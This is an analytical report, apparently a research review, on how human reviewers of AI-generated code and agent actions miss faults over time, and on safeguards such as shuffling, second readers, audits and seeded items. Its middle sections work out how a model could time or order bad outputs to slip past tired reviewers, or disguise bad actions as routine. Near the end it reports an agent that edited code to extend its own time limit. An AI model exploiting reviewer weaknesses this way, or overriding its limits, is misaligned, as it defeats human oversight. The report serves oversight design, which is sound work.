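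The missing information is how many of the pull requests were bad. Suppose that a reviewer can reject a pull request only by requesting changes, and starts out catching 60% of bad pull requests and rejecting 2% of good ones. If this reviewer requests changes in 11.2% of reviews, about 16% of the pull requests must be bad. The rate of requested changes would fall to 5.6% if the agents improved until only 6% were bad and the reviewer stayed just as careful. It would also fall to 5.6% if the agents didn't improve and the reviewer, with the same d′, demanded more evidence before rejecting, until the catch rate was only 34%. Someone who has only the verdicts can't tell which of these happened.

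Evidence from merged code is mixed on how much trust the agents deserved. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers undid 6.1% of Codex's merged changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human-written ones and 14.5% of Devin's. Copilot's rate of 12.5% was statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Reviewers who at first approved agents' code less readily than human-written code may therefore have been too suspicious of some agents. But *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that agents' code needed more corrective work and introduced more security weaknesses than human-written code. These overall comparisons don't show whether the agents' code was improving as approvals rose.

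*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 human code reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Developers who had done more reviews in total were less likely to catch the defect. Overload or habituation could explain this, but the busiest reviewers may also get the hardest changes.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, which might reduce habituation but would also discard whatever a reviewer had correctly learned about an agent.

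### The wording of reviewers' comments

If reviewers were becoming careless, their comments might become vaguer before their approvals rose, which would give an organisation some warning. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 10,104 inline comments from the same dataset. It found the same rise in approvals, but this isn't independent confirmation because the paper used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews.

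The researchers measured the variety of each comment's vocabulary, how unpredictable its words were, how often it referred to specific code, and whether it proposed an action or asked a question. None of these measures declined reliably. About 73% of comments in the first tenth of reviewers' experience proposed an action or asked a question, compared with 71% in the last tenth. The average comment stayed at about 17.5 words, so the fall in words per review came from reviewers writing fewer comments.

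This result is equally consistent with a reviewer who approves some pull requests unread and reads the rest as carefully as ever, and with one who reads them all but finds fewer faults.

Yu, Liu and Zhang did find a subtler change. They used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings got similar numbers. Each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would have if the same comments had been split at random, though different people changed in different ways. They interpret this as a drift in personal style. But a reviewer who commented on login code in March and payment code in June would show the same pattern without any change in style or care.

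A classifier that used these numbers to tell late comments from early ones scored 0.74 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for labelling every comment "late". Approval also tended to change before the comments became more or less specific, so wording looks like a poor early warning.

### Defects that pass the automated checks

Researchers can plant defects themselves so that they know which code is faulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code in two tasks. In another two, its code had a defect that the automated checks didn't catch. In the remaining two, a defect made the checks fail, and a message explained the problem.

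Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more tasks, with the kinds in the same order. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They knew that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but here two thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind, so the rarity of defects can't explain the misses. The share of people who fixed a defect varied widely from one defect to another. In one task, the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In another, the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, and only 1 of 12 fixed it.

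In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so an organisation would learn little about missed defects by asking reviewers how confident they were.

Most failures occurred even though participants had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory automated checks, but they examined a risk relevant to the task in only 40 and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant. Running the supplied example three times, for instance, appears as activity in the logs but can't reveal the refund problem.

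Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the fix, so the difference doesn't prove that reading more slowly improves detection.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, so they showed no sign of getting worse as the session went on. Practice may have helped, or the results they saw between rounds, which made many of them aware that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

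### When one correct task comes in between

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people check the next piece of code more carefully. Overall, it seemed to make no difference. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. But the order of tasks after the failure seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of the 11 that were separated from it by one correct task.

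If the effect is real, a failure makes reviewers more careful, but a single success is enough to undo that extra care. This would be the opposite of alternation bias, in which people who have just rejected one item are more likely to approve the next.

The samples are too small to support strong conclusions. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 cases from only six. Even if every case were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from 29% to 71% for the first group and from below 1% to 41% for the second. Results from the same person aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. If participants had fixed one more of the 11 defects, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.14, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The researchers also ran a stricter test on the actual results, treating people rather than tasks as the unit, and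 got a p-value of 0.046.

The two groups also differed in other ways. For the group with a correct task in between, the silent defect was always the last task of its round, whereas half of the people in the other group met it second. The groups shared only two of the six programming tasks, although the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 40% of 35 cases is 14 fixes but the two groups add up to 13.

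The overall comparison is also hard to interpret. Everyone saw a visible failure in the first round, so the "before" cases in the second round, half of the total, came from people who had just seen one. In the researchers' favour, they had expected any effect to be strongest straight after a failure. They describe the result as suggestive, and using it to predict what reviewers will miss would require a much larger experiment.

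### An experiment that could separate fatigue from justified trust

Defect rates after merging would help show whether reviewers have become careless, and Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest they would be the cleanest test. These rates couldn't settle the question alone, because they could stay flat if agents improved while reviewers became less careful.

A better study would plant pull requests of known quality, both good and bad, at random positions in reviewers' normal queues, so that better code couldn't explain a change in the catch rate. Researchers could then calculate d′ and the criterion as well.

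The researchers would also need to assign reviewers at random to conditions that vary rest and the agent's track record separately, because tiredness, habituation and earned trust should produce different results.

| Condition | If reviewers are tired | If they are habituated | If they have learned to trust the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rest before the planted items | Catch rate recovers | Catch rate recovers partly | No change |
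| More faults in the preceding items, with the same workload | Little change | Some recovery, if faults break the routine | Catch rate rises |
| Reviewers know the true fault rate from the start | Catch rate still falls | Catch rate still falls | No fall |
| Pull requests in the same format from an unfamiliar agent | No change | Little change | Catch rate rises |

To find out whether the trust was justified, researchers could compare the shift in the reviewers' criterion with the shift calculated from the formula for β, given the faults those reviewers had seen. A reviewer who became far more lenient than the agent's record warranted would be overtrusting the agent, even if fully rested.

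Such a study would need about 350 planted defects in each condition, roughly five times as many as in the whole of *Looks Fine to Me*, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%. It would need more if each reviewer saw several defects. Someone would also have to remove approved defects before they reached the main code.

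## Whether a model could gain by choosing the order of its outputs

A coding agent that submits sixty changes has some say over when a reviewer sees each one. If reviewers miss more faults at some points in a queue than at others, the agent could get more bad items approved by placing them at the weak points. For this to be a serious threat to human oversight, four things have to be true:

1. The chance of missing a bad item depends on its position in the queue or on the items just before it.
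2. The model influences the order in which the reviewer sees its outputs.
3. The model can predict whether a given position makes a miss more likely or less likely.
4. Nothing later in the process catches the error.

Each holds in some kinds of review, but they rarely all hold at once.

### The direction and size of the effect

The table compares items reviewed late with items reviewed early, or items that follow approvals with items that follow a rejection. "Approval" means letting the item through, such as by clearing a bag, running a command, granting asylum or giving a good mark. "All items" in the last column means that researchers measured the change only for good and bad items together.

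| Type of review | Position | Bad item's chance of approval | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory watches | Late in the watch | Higher | 10 to 20 points |
| Baggage screening | After 30 minutes | Higher at a fast pace, unchanged at a slower one | 7 points at a fast pace |
| Breast screening, England | 200th case since a break | No significant change | Odds of detection about 8% lower (from 21% lower to 3% higher) |
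| Breast screening, Norway | 150th case instead of the 10th | Higher | 2.7 points |
| Permission prompts | After 50 or more prompts | Higher | 12 points |
| AI-written code with planted defects | After a correct task instead of a visible failure | Possibly higher | 41 points, from only 35 cases |
| AI-written code on GitHub | Last tenth of a person's reviews | Unknown | Approvals up 14.5 points, all items |
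| Asylum judges | After granting a case | Lower | 0.5 to 3.3 points, all items |
| Loan officers | After approving a loan | Lower | 8 points when pay ignored accuracy, all items |
| Parole boards | Late in a session | Lower | About 30 points in the newer data, all items |
| Exam grading | 51st to 60th paper | Lower | 0.21 standard deviations, all items |

The effects of a late position conflict. A tired or habituated user is more likely to approve a bad command that comes late, but a weak exam paper gets a lower grade if it is marked late. Georgetown University estimates the grading penalty at three to four points out of 100. In English breast screening, a late position made no detectable difference to cancer detection, and the trial that reversed the second reader's order found no benefit.

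Opposing effects can also apply to the same item. After a run of approved outputs, habituation would make a reviewer more likely to approve a bad one, while alternation bias would make them more likely to reject it. Pei and colleagues cite a study of a high-stakes hiring process in which candidates were less likely to pass if the evaluators had just been generous to someone else. Contrast effects could also work against the bad output, since a poor one might stand out after a run of excellent ones. Chen and colleagues mention an experiment in which speed daters were more likely to turn someone down after meeting a very attractive person.

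On balance, a model would probably gain by placing a bad output late in the sequence. Alternation bias is probably weak among reviewers who approve nearly everything. The two closest experiments, on permission prompts and planted defects, also suggest that reviewers miss more after a run of good items. But the permission-prompt experiment may not have randomised the position of the dangerous command, and the planted-defect experiment was very small.

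### How much control a model has over the order

In most of these cases, the party under review had little or no control over the order. In the English mammogram trial, software chose at random whether each reader went through a batch forwards or backwards, and asylum courts hear cases in order of filing. Students choose when to hand in their work, but this hardly affects when graders mark it. Pei and colleagues found that graders followed submission order for less than 0.5% of the work in their main sample.

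Code review is similar. An agent can choose when to open a pull request, but the reviewer decides when to read it and what to read first. In the GitHub data, pull requests waited a median of 13.5 hours in the later half of people's experience, long enough for a reviewer to do plenty of other work first. At least 108 of the 400 reviewers handled changes from more than one agent. An agent in that position can't observe which item the reviewer read just before its own, or how tired the reviewer is.

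A permission prompt gives the agent much more control because it appears when the agent reaches that step, and the work stops until the user answers. Even so, the task limits the possible orders, since an agent can't test code before writing it or send a file that doesn't exist yet. Extensive reordering would also slow the work, which the user might notice.

Many users of coding agents no longer review every action. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands, according to Anthropic. The order of actions can't affect users' verdicts on actions they never see. These users face a larger risk, but it doesn't depend on sequence effects.

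### Predicting how a reviewer will change

To exploit order, a model would need to predict which way its reviewer's approval rate was likely to drift, and the average trend is a poor guide to individuals. Yu and colleagues found that among GitHub reviewers whose approval rate for agents' code shifted by at least five percentage points, 35% became less approving, although the general trend was towards more approval. Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything and five approved everything, so their rates didn't vary at all.

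The results for individual agents are also uncertain. The 9.1-point rise in approval of Copilot's code has a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 12.3, but the intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor all include zero. But people who reviewed several agents shifted by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This is weak evidence that the tendency depends more on the reviewer than on the agent, since it comes from only 75 pairings of a reviewer with an agent. If so, a model would need a record of the particular reviewer to gain by choosing the order of its outputs.

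Reviewers' comments might provide clues, but they are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found in their later study of comment wording that some people concentrate on tests and others on naming or documentation, so no single measure could track everyone. Pei and colleagues mention a crowdsourcing experiment in which the link between position and rating varied by item.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a machine could learn to cause human mistakes by reordering the items in a task. People recruited online saw 350 shapes in quick succession. They had to press the space bar for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They then trained a second program to rearrange the shapes so that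 the imitation made as many errors as possible. This program couldn't change the number of each shape, and it didn't receive any particular person's responses.

When 139 new people saw the shapes in the program's order, they made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order. That is 23% more, but only about two more errors per person. If all the extra errors involved the 35 rare shapes, people failed to hold back about six percentage points more often. Dezfouli and colleagues call the increase modest but consider it an achievement in such a simple task.

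The experiment shows that a program can exploit order without knowing the individual, if it has data on similar people doing the same task. The 139 people took part after the other 770, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two orders. They also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. The task, pressing a key within a fraction of a second, is much closer to Mackworth's clock than to reading a pull request. Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency CSIRO, described the research as theoretical in the agency's news release (CSIRO, 2021).

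Another of their experiments shows how much the training data matters. People repeatedly chose between two squares, and a program set in advance which choices would earn a reward. It was designed to make people prefer one square while giving both the same number of rewards. A program trained on human data got simulated people to choose the favoured square 76% of the time, and real people 70%. A program trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58% with the simulated people, where 50% would mean no preference. These programs controlled rewards rather than order, but a model choosing the order of its outputs would probably also lose much of its advantage if its assumptions about its reviewer were wrong.

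### Errors that later checks would catch

A second check can make the order of outputs almost irrelevant if its performance doesn't decline over a session. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the automated check did as well late in a session as early, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even if a model had ordered its outputs so that the testers caught nothing, the combined rate would have fallen by only 0.6 percentage points.

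Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the automated check with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. Still, a model attempting a bad action would have more to gain from weaknesses in the check than from the user's tiredness.

In English breast screening, a second reader and arbitration can catch what the first reader misses. For code, automated tests may expose a fault before anyone merges it, and developers can undo a change afterwards. These safeguards are less useful when an action does its damage immediately, for example by deleting the only copy of a file or sending private data to a stranger.

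Order therefore matters most when one person's approval is the only barrier to an irreversible action. This was usually the case for Claude Code users who kept permission prompts on. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans but left it optional for enterprise customers.

### The most that ordering could add

For a single bad item, the greatest possible gain from ordering is

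gain = average catch rate across the queue − catch rate at the weakest position

Suppose the catch rate for dangerous commands falls evenly over a session, from 17% at the first prompt to 5% at the last. The average is 11%, so reviewers approve a dangerous command 89% of the time when it appears at a random position and 95% of the time when it comes last. Putting the command last would therefore add six percentage points to a failure rate that is already very high.

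By contrast, a model gains nothing from ordering its outputs if the reviewer catches 80% of bad items throughout, because a bad item gets through 20% of the time wherever it appears. The table also includes the reviewer from the first section whose catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, and the Norwegian radiologists between their 10th and 150th cases. Its figures for both are based on an even decline.

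| Reviewer | Catch rate, start to end | Approved at a random position | Approved at the weakest position | Gain from ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code tester | 17% to 5% | 89% | 95% | 6 points |
| Steady reviewer | 80% throughout | 20% | 20% | None |
| Reviewer who grows reluctant to reject | 80% to 60% | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Norwegian radiologist | 88.6% to 85.9% | 13% | 14% | About 1 point |

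A model's gain from ordering its outputs can never exceed the reviewer's average catch rate, so the model can gain little against a reviewer who catches almost nothing. It would gain most against someone who reviews well when fresh and much worse later. If an organisation trained its reviewers to catch 80% of bad items at the start of a session but did nothing about the later decline, ordering could become more valuable to the model even as the total number of misses fell.

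The six-point figure depends on the catch rate declining evenly. Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, more than the assumed average of 11%. If 13.6% is the right average for a random position, the gain is about nine points. But the true gain is smaller if the late catch rate is low partly because careless testers got through more prompts.

These figures also assume that the model knows at which position review is weakest. If it chooses the last position for a reviewer who gets stricter over the session, it loses about as much as it would have gained with one who became more lenient. Suppose that drift within a session varied among reviewers as it did over several months on GitHub, where 52% became more lenient, 28% became stricter and 20% did not change. If the shifts were equally large in both directions, a model that always chose the last position would gain an average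 of about 1.4 points instead of six.

A model could try to learn the pattern from experience, but small differences take a lot of data to detect. It would need about 320 bad items in each position to have an 80% chance of telling an 89% approval rate from a 95% one. For the one-point difference among Norwegian radiologists, it would need roughly 10,000. Dezfouli and colleagues had data on about 27,000 rare shapes, which is more than a single reviewer would ever provide. But a developer that trained a model on millions of users' approvals might have enough data, even without looking for the pattern.

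Ordering could matter more if a model had several bad items to get past a reviewer. Suppose there are five, and the reviewer judges each independently. All five get through 56% of the time at a catch rate of 11%, and 77% of the time at 5%. That 21-point difference matters if the first rejection would lead someone to stop the agent and investigate. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because some reviewers approve everything and would miss all five in any order. Five bad items would also make faults less rare, which tends to make people better at finding them.

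### Repeated login requests

Intruders have already exploited tired approvers in another setting, phone login requests. Many organisations use *multifactor authentication*, which requires something more than a password. In one common version, the user types a password and then presses "approve" in a phone app. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that someone who has stolen a password can send the owner hundreds of these requests in a short time. The intruder gets in if the owner approves even one, whether by accident, out of annoyance, or because they think it is genuine.

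Volume matters more than order here. The unwanted requests are all alike and all bad, so the intruder isn't choosing where to place a bad request among good ones. Fatigue may help the intruder, but it isn't necessary. Even if a person had a constant 1% chance of approving each request by mistake, the chance of at least one approval in 100 requests would be 63%.

CISA recommends *number matching*, which requires the user to type a number from the login screen into the phone app. A user who didn't start the login can't see the number, so sending more requests doesn't help the intruder. In an alert accompanying the guidance, CISA (2022) called number matching an interim measure, weaker than login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details). In the guidance, CISA also advises security teams to investigate refused requests, because a refusal may mean that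 someone has stolen the password.

Number matching wouldn't work as well for a coding agent's permission prompts as it does for logins. It blocks false logins because only the person at the login screen can see the number. But an agent's safe and dangerous commands both come from a session that the user started, and the user could copy a number from the screen without understanding either command. Number matching would interrupt a habit of clicking, but it would also make every approval take more effort.

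Repeated requests are still a concern for AI oversight because an agent that tries again after each refusal gets several chances to win one approval, even if it is only trying to finish its task. Limiting its control over the order of its requests wouldn't remove that advantage.

### Evidence from deployed models

None of the main studies of permission prompts, agent-written code or AI suggestions reports a model ordering its outputs to get a bad one approved, but these studies weren't designed to detect this. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers chose when testers saw the dangerous command. Yu and colleagues examined reviewers' verdicts, not the agents' reasons for submitting work when they did. The program that rearranged shapes learned to exploit order only because Dezfouli and colleagues had trained it to.

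Evidence is lacking partly because there has been little research. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an AI system fail. They found only nine that engaged meaningfully with how people use or respond to AI systems. They may have missed some, since they narrowed the list using keywords and an automated measure of similarity before checking papers by hand. The list also wouldn't include most psychological research on sequence effects.

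Even a deliberate search might not give a clear answer. George, Iyer and colleagues write in *Attractor Inversion* that there was no practical way to detect whether a system was using rewards to steer people covertly. They propose an audit for this, but it covers rewards, not the order of outputs. To study order, an investigator could check an agent's logs to see whether bad items appeared late in sessions more often than chance would predict. But agents might also make more mistakes late in a session because the remaining work is harder or because they have lost track of earlier instructions. To distinguish these causes from deliberate ordering, the investigator could give the agent the same tasks with and without a human reviewer and compare where the bad items fell.

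## Ways of arranging review that reduce the risk

The simplest protection against a model that chooses the order of its outputs is to have software outside its control collect a batch and shuffle it before review. A bad output is then equally likely to appear anywhere in the batch. For the Claude Code testers, this would remove an advantage of about six percentage points. Shuffling works however reviewers' judgment changes over a session, so the case for it doesn't depend on the disputed evidence about fatigue.

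However, shuffling does not change the average catch rate, so the testers would still approve about 89% of dangerous commands. A model could also pad the queue with harmless outputs, which would make bad ones rarer and easier to miss, whatever the order.

Some outputs, such as successive permission prompts, can't be shuffled because they depend on one another. A reviewer who sees a change to a program before the change it builds on may not be able to judge either. Shuffling can also hide a danger that lies in a combination of steps, such as copying private data into a file and then sending the file to someone. It is safer to bundle dependent steps into one item and shuffle the bundles. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar approach called batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the reviewer all the changes together. Their position paper doesn't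 test this or any of its other proposals.

Shuffling outputs in small groups does little to reduce the risk. Suppose the catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over sixty items, and the software shuffles each group of ten as it arrives. A model that puts its bad output in the last group still gets it approved 94% of the time, compared with 95% if it could choose the last position. The software would have to shuffle the whole queue or give each group to a fresh reviewer.

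### Second readers

A second reader can raise the catch rate itself. If two readers each miss 30% of bad items, and their misses are independent, both miss only 9%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the same example but warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent. Let m be the share of bad items that each reader misses, and r the correlation between their misses, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means that both readers miss exactly the same items. The share that both miss is

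m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each reader misses 30% of problems (m = 30%) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), both readers miss the same problem about 20% of the time. The second reader then catches about a third of the problems the first reader missed, instead of the 70% expected if their misses were independent.

Reviewers tend to miss the same items because some items are hard for everyone. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared eight radiologists reading alone with the 28 pairs they could form, assuming that each pair settled disagreements by discussion. The average catch rate rose from 63.9% to 68.6%. If misses had been independent and every cancer that either reader spotted had counted, the rate would have risen to 87%, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.8. Some of the missed cancers probably weren't visible on the images, so extra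 readers wouldn't have caught them.

Second readers also raise false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two people read without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers detected 616 cancers, and the second readers detected 82 more. The second readers also recalled 530 more women who did not have cancer. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first readers.

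Another worry is *social loafing*, in which people try less hard because they share a task. Cymek tested this in two experiments with simulated mammograms. In each, about 20 people searched the images alone and 40 worked in teams of two, one after the other. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither group reduced its effort. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did, but they didn't find significantly fewer targets and they raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, teams found more targets than people working alone.

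Second reviewers may slacken more when the first reviewer is reliable. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people who checked a document after a colleague had reviewed it spent less time and missed more errors if the colleague was highly reliable, but not if the colleague was less reliable. A person who reviews work after a good automated check is in much the same position as the people with the highly reliable colleague.

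Hiding the first verdict is therefore an easy precaution, though the evidence from real clinics is weaker. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in cancer detection when English second readers couldn't see the first decision. Fewer women were called back, 3.96% instead of 4.16%. But the first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women in these cases, so some of the difference must come from the clinics themselves.

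Reversing one reader's order didn't improve detection in the English trial, but nobody was trying to exploit the order. If a model were trying to, reversal would help, because any item that comes late for one reader comes early for the other.

### Random audits

An organisation can recheck a random sample of approved items, which takes less work than reviewing everything twice. Suppose the first reviewer approves 89% of bad items, and an auditor rechecks a fifth of all approvals and catches 80% of the bad items in that sample. The audit then catches 16% (0.2 × 0.8) of the bad items that the first reviewer approved, so about 75% (0.89 × 0.84) of all bad items pass both stages.

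That is a modest improvement for a single item, but it grows if a model has to get several past review. Ten bad items would all pass the first reviewer about 31% of the time, but they would all pass both stages only about 5% of the time.

These figures optimistically assume that selection for audit and every judgement are independent. Suppose the auditor catches every bad item of four equally common kinds and none of a fifth. The auditor's catch rate is still 80%, but if all ten bad items are of the same kind, chosen at random, all ten now pass about 9% of the time. If the model could identify the kind the auditor misses, it could produce only that kind, and the audit would catch none of the bad items.

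Auditors have to choose which approvals to recheck after the model has submitted its work, or the model could put its bad items where nobody will recheck them. They can also recheck later approvals more often than earlier ones. If the first reviewer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, auditors could recheck 13% of the earliest approvals and 27% of the latest, raising the share evenly in between. A bad item would then have a 74% or 75% chance of passing at any position, for about the same amount of work as even sampling. That would remove nearly all of the model's gain from choosing the order of its items, but only if the organisation knows how its reviewers' catch rate changes.

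Audits come too late for an action that does its damage at once, unless the agent has to wait for the auditor.

Audits can also show when it is safe to review less. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies the standard rule that if k randomly chosen items are all clean, the fault rate is probably below about 3/k, with 95% confidence. It takes about 300 clean audits to show that fewer than 1% of outputs are faulty, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. If the auditors catch only 80% of faults, they need about 375 clean audits instead of 300. The rule also assumes that the system keeps behaving as it did during the audits.

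### Seeded items

When real bad items are rare, audits find too few of them to measure how well reviewers do. Seeded items solve this because the organisation knows where they are. The number needed to estimate a catch rate p to within a margin of e, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 246 seeded items. Measuring it to within ten points takes about 62. If one item in sixty is a seed, 246 seeds are spread over nearly 15,000 items, so an organisation could measure a whole team fairly soon but would need a long time to measure one person. To compare the catch rates early and late in a session, with each measured to within five points, it would need about 246 seeds in each part.

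The estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches depends on which kinds of error are planted. In an experiment with an AI reviewer, Lijo planted several kinds of wrong figure in short financial reports. The reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company. These figures left an obvious duplicate in the report. It caught between 44% and 67% of each of the other kinds, such as figures with swapped digits or from the wrong period. An organisation that planted only duplicates would have badly overestimated how well its reviewer caught the other kinds.

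How closely seeds resemble real faults also matters if they are meant to keep reviewers alert. In the letter-search experiments with scattered seeds, people got much better at finding targets like the seeds and barely better at finding others. If reviewers can recognise a seed by its style, they may learn to look for that style instead of for faults.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests two ways to make convincing seeded errors. An organisation can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes that no AI would make. It can also reuse real errors that people have already corrected. These look natural, but there may not be enough of them, and they include only the kinds of error that somebody noticed.

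Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed seed should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but a single miss is weak evidence of fatigue. A reviewer with a steady catch rate of 80% misses one seed in five, so acting on every miss would often interrupt people who were working normally. That reviewer would miss two seeds in a row by chance only 4% of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each item, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. As the GitHub reviews showed, such changes can also mean that the agent has improved. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may adjust their behavior to score well once managers use the results to judge them.

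### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks and shifts that divide long tasks among several people. The evidence for breaks is mixed. They helped Mackworth's watchers, made no difference to airport screeners in the laboratory, and mainly led mammogram readers to raise more false alarms.

Breaks can't help much if reviewers miss most bad items from the start. They could still keep the catch rate from falling as far, which would reduce the gain from ordering the items. If the catch rate drops from 17% at the same pace as before, but a break after every twenty items fully restores it, the rate never falls below about 13%.

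The table compares several arrangements for a reviewer whose catch rate would otherwise fall evenly from 17% to 5% over sixty items. It assumes that judgements are independent and that second readers are as good as the first.

| Arrangement | Bad item passes at a random position | Bad item passes at the weakest position | Gain from ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 89% | 95% | 6 points |
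| One reviewer, random order set by software | 89% | Model can't choose | None |
| One reviewer, break after every 20 items | 85% | 87% | 2 points |
| One reviewer, a fifth of approvals audited | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Second reader, same order | 79% | 90% | 11 points |
| Second reader, opposite order | 79% | 79% | Less than 1 point |

Adding a second reader who follows the same order would let fewer bad items pass but nearly double the gain from ordering, because both readers would be weakest on the last item. With a starting catch rate of 17%, even the best of these arrangements lets three quarters of bad items through.

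Rotation moves people between tasks before they settle into a routine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people could also alternate between doing a task with and without AI, which would keep up the skills they need to judge the AI's work. If the catch rate has fallen because of habituation, a change of task might restore it. Rotation would also make it harder for a model to learn one person's habits. However, reviewers who are new to a task know less about the system and its usual faults.

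### Reviewer time and fewer requests

Second readers, audits, seeds and breaks all use up reviewers' time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L the minutes that each needs for a proper review, and C the minutes that reviewers have. A reviewer with six hours can give sixty items six minutes each. If the agent produces 120 items, the reviewer must either halve the time for each or leave half of them unread. A second reader for every item uses up as much time as doubling the queue.

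A study of American patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence of how having less time affects review. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers may only delay the problem. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by about 2.6 years. Naito therefore recommends limiting how much work enters review. The argument is theoretical and concerns institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A company that runs its own agents can decide how much work they produce, so it can keep V within its limits.

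L isn't fixed either, because the time worth spending on an item depends on how likely it is to be faulty and how bad a miss would be. In a model by Lijo, the chance of finding a fault rises with the time spent looking, but each extra minute adds less. Suppose a fault takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to fix, while a miss leads to ten hours of later work. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on each item if 10% are faulty, but less than one minute if 1% are. If a miss leads to 1,000 hours of work, even a 1% fault rate justifies about 24 minutes per item. A time limit suited to catching typing errors could therefore be much too short for checking a command that can delete a database.

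One way to find that time is to have people review fewer outputs. Suppose an agent produces 600 outputs, ten of them bad, and a rule lets 500 routine ones through without review. If only one of those 500 is bad, the reviewer sees nine bad outputs in 100 instead of ten in 600, and has six times as long to review each output. Because the rule lets one bad output through, the reviewer catches more bad outputs overall only if their catch rate rises by more than a ninth, for example from 45% to above 50%.

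It is uncertain whether people would use the extra time. Showing fewer prompts didn't help in Yan's experiment, though that session was too short for overload to matter much. A model could also exploit the rule by disguising a bad action as a routine one. The rule should therefore depend on what an action can do, such as reach the internet or change files outside the project, rather than on how the agent describes it.

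Something other than the agent also has to enforce the rule. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested an agent that automates research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*). Passi and Singh, who studied how a computational biology laboratory evaluates agents, recommend that organisations give people the job of oversight only if they also give them the time, training and authority to do it.

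### Paying people to check

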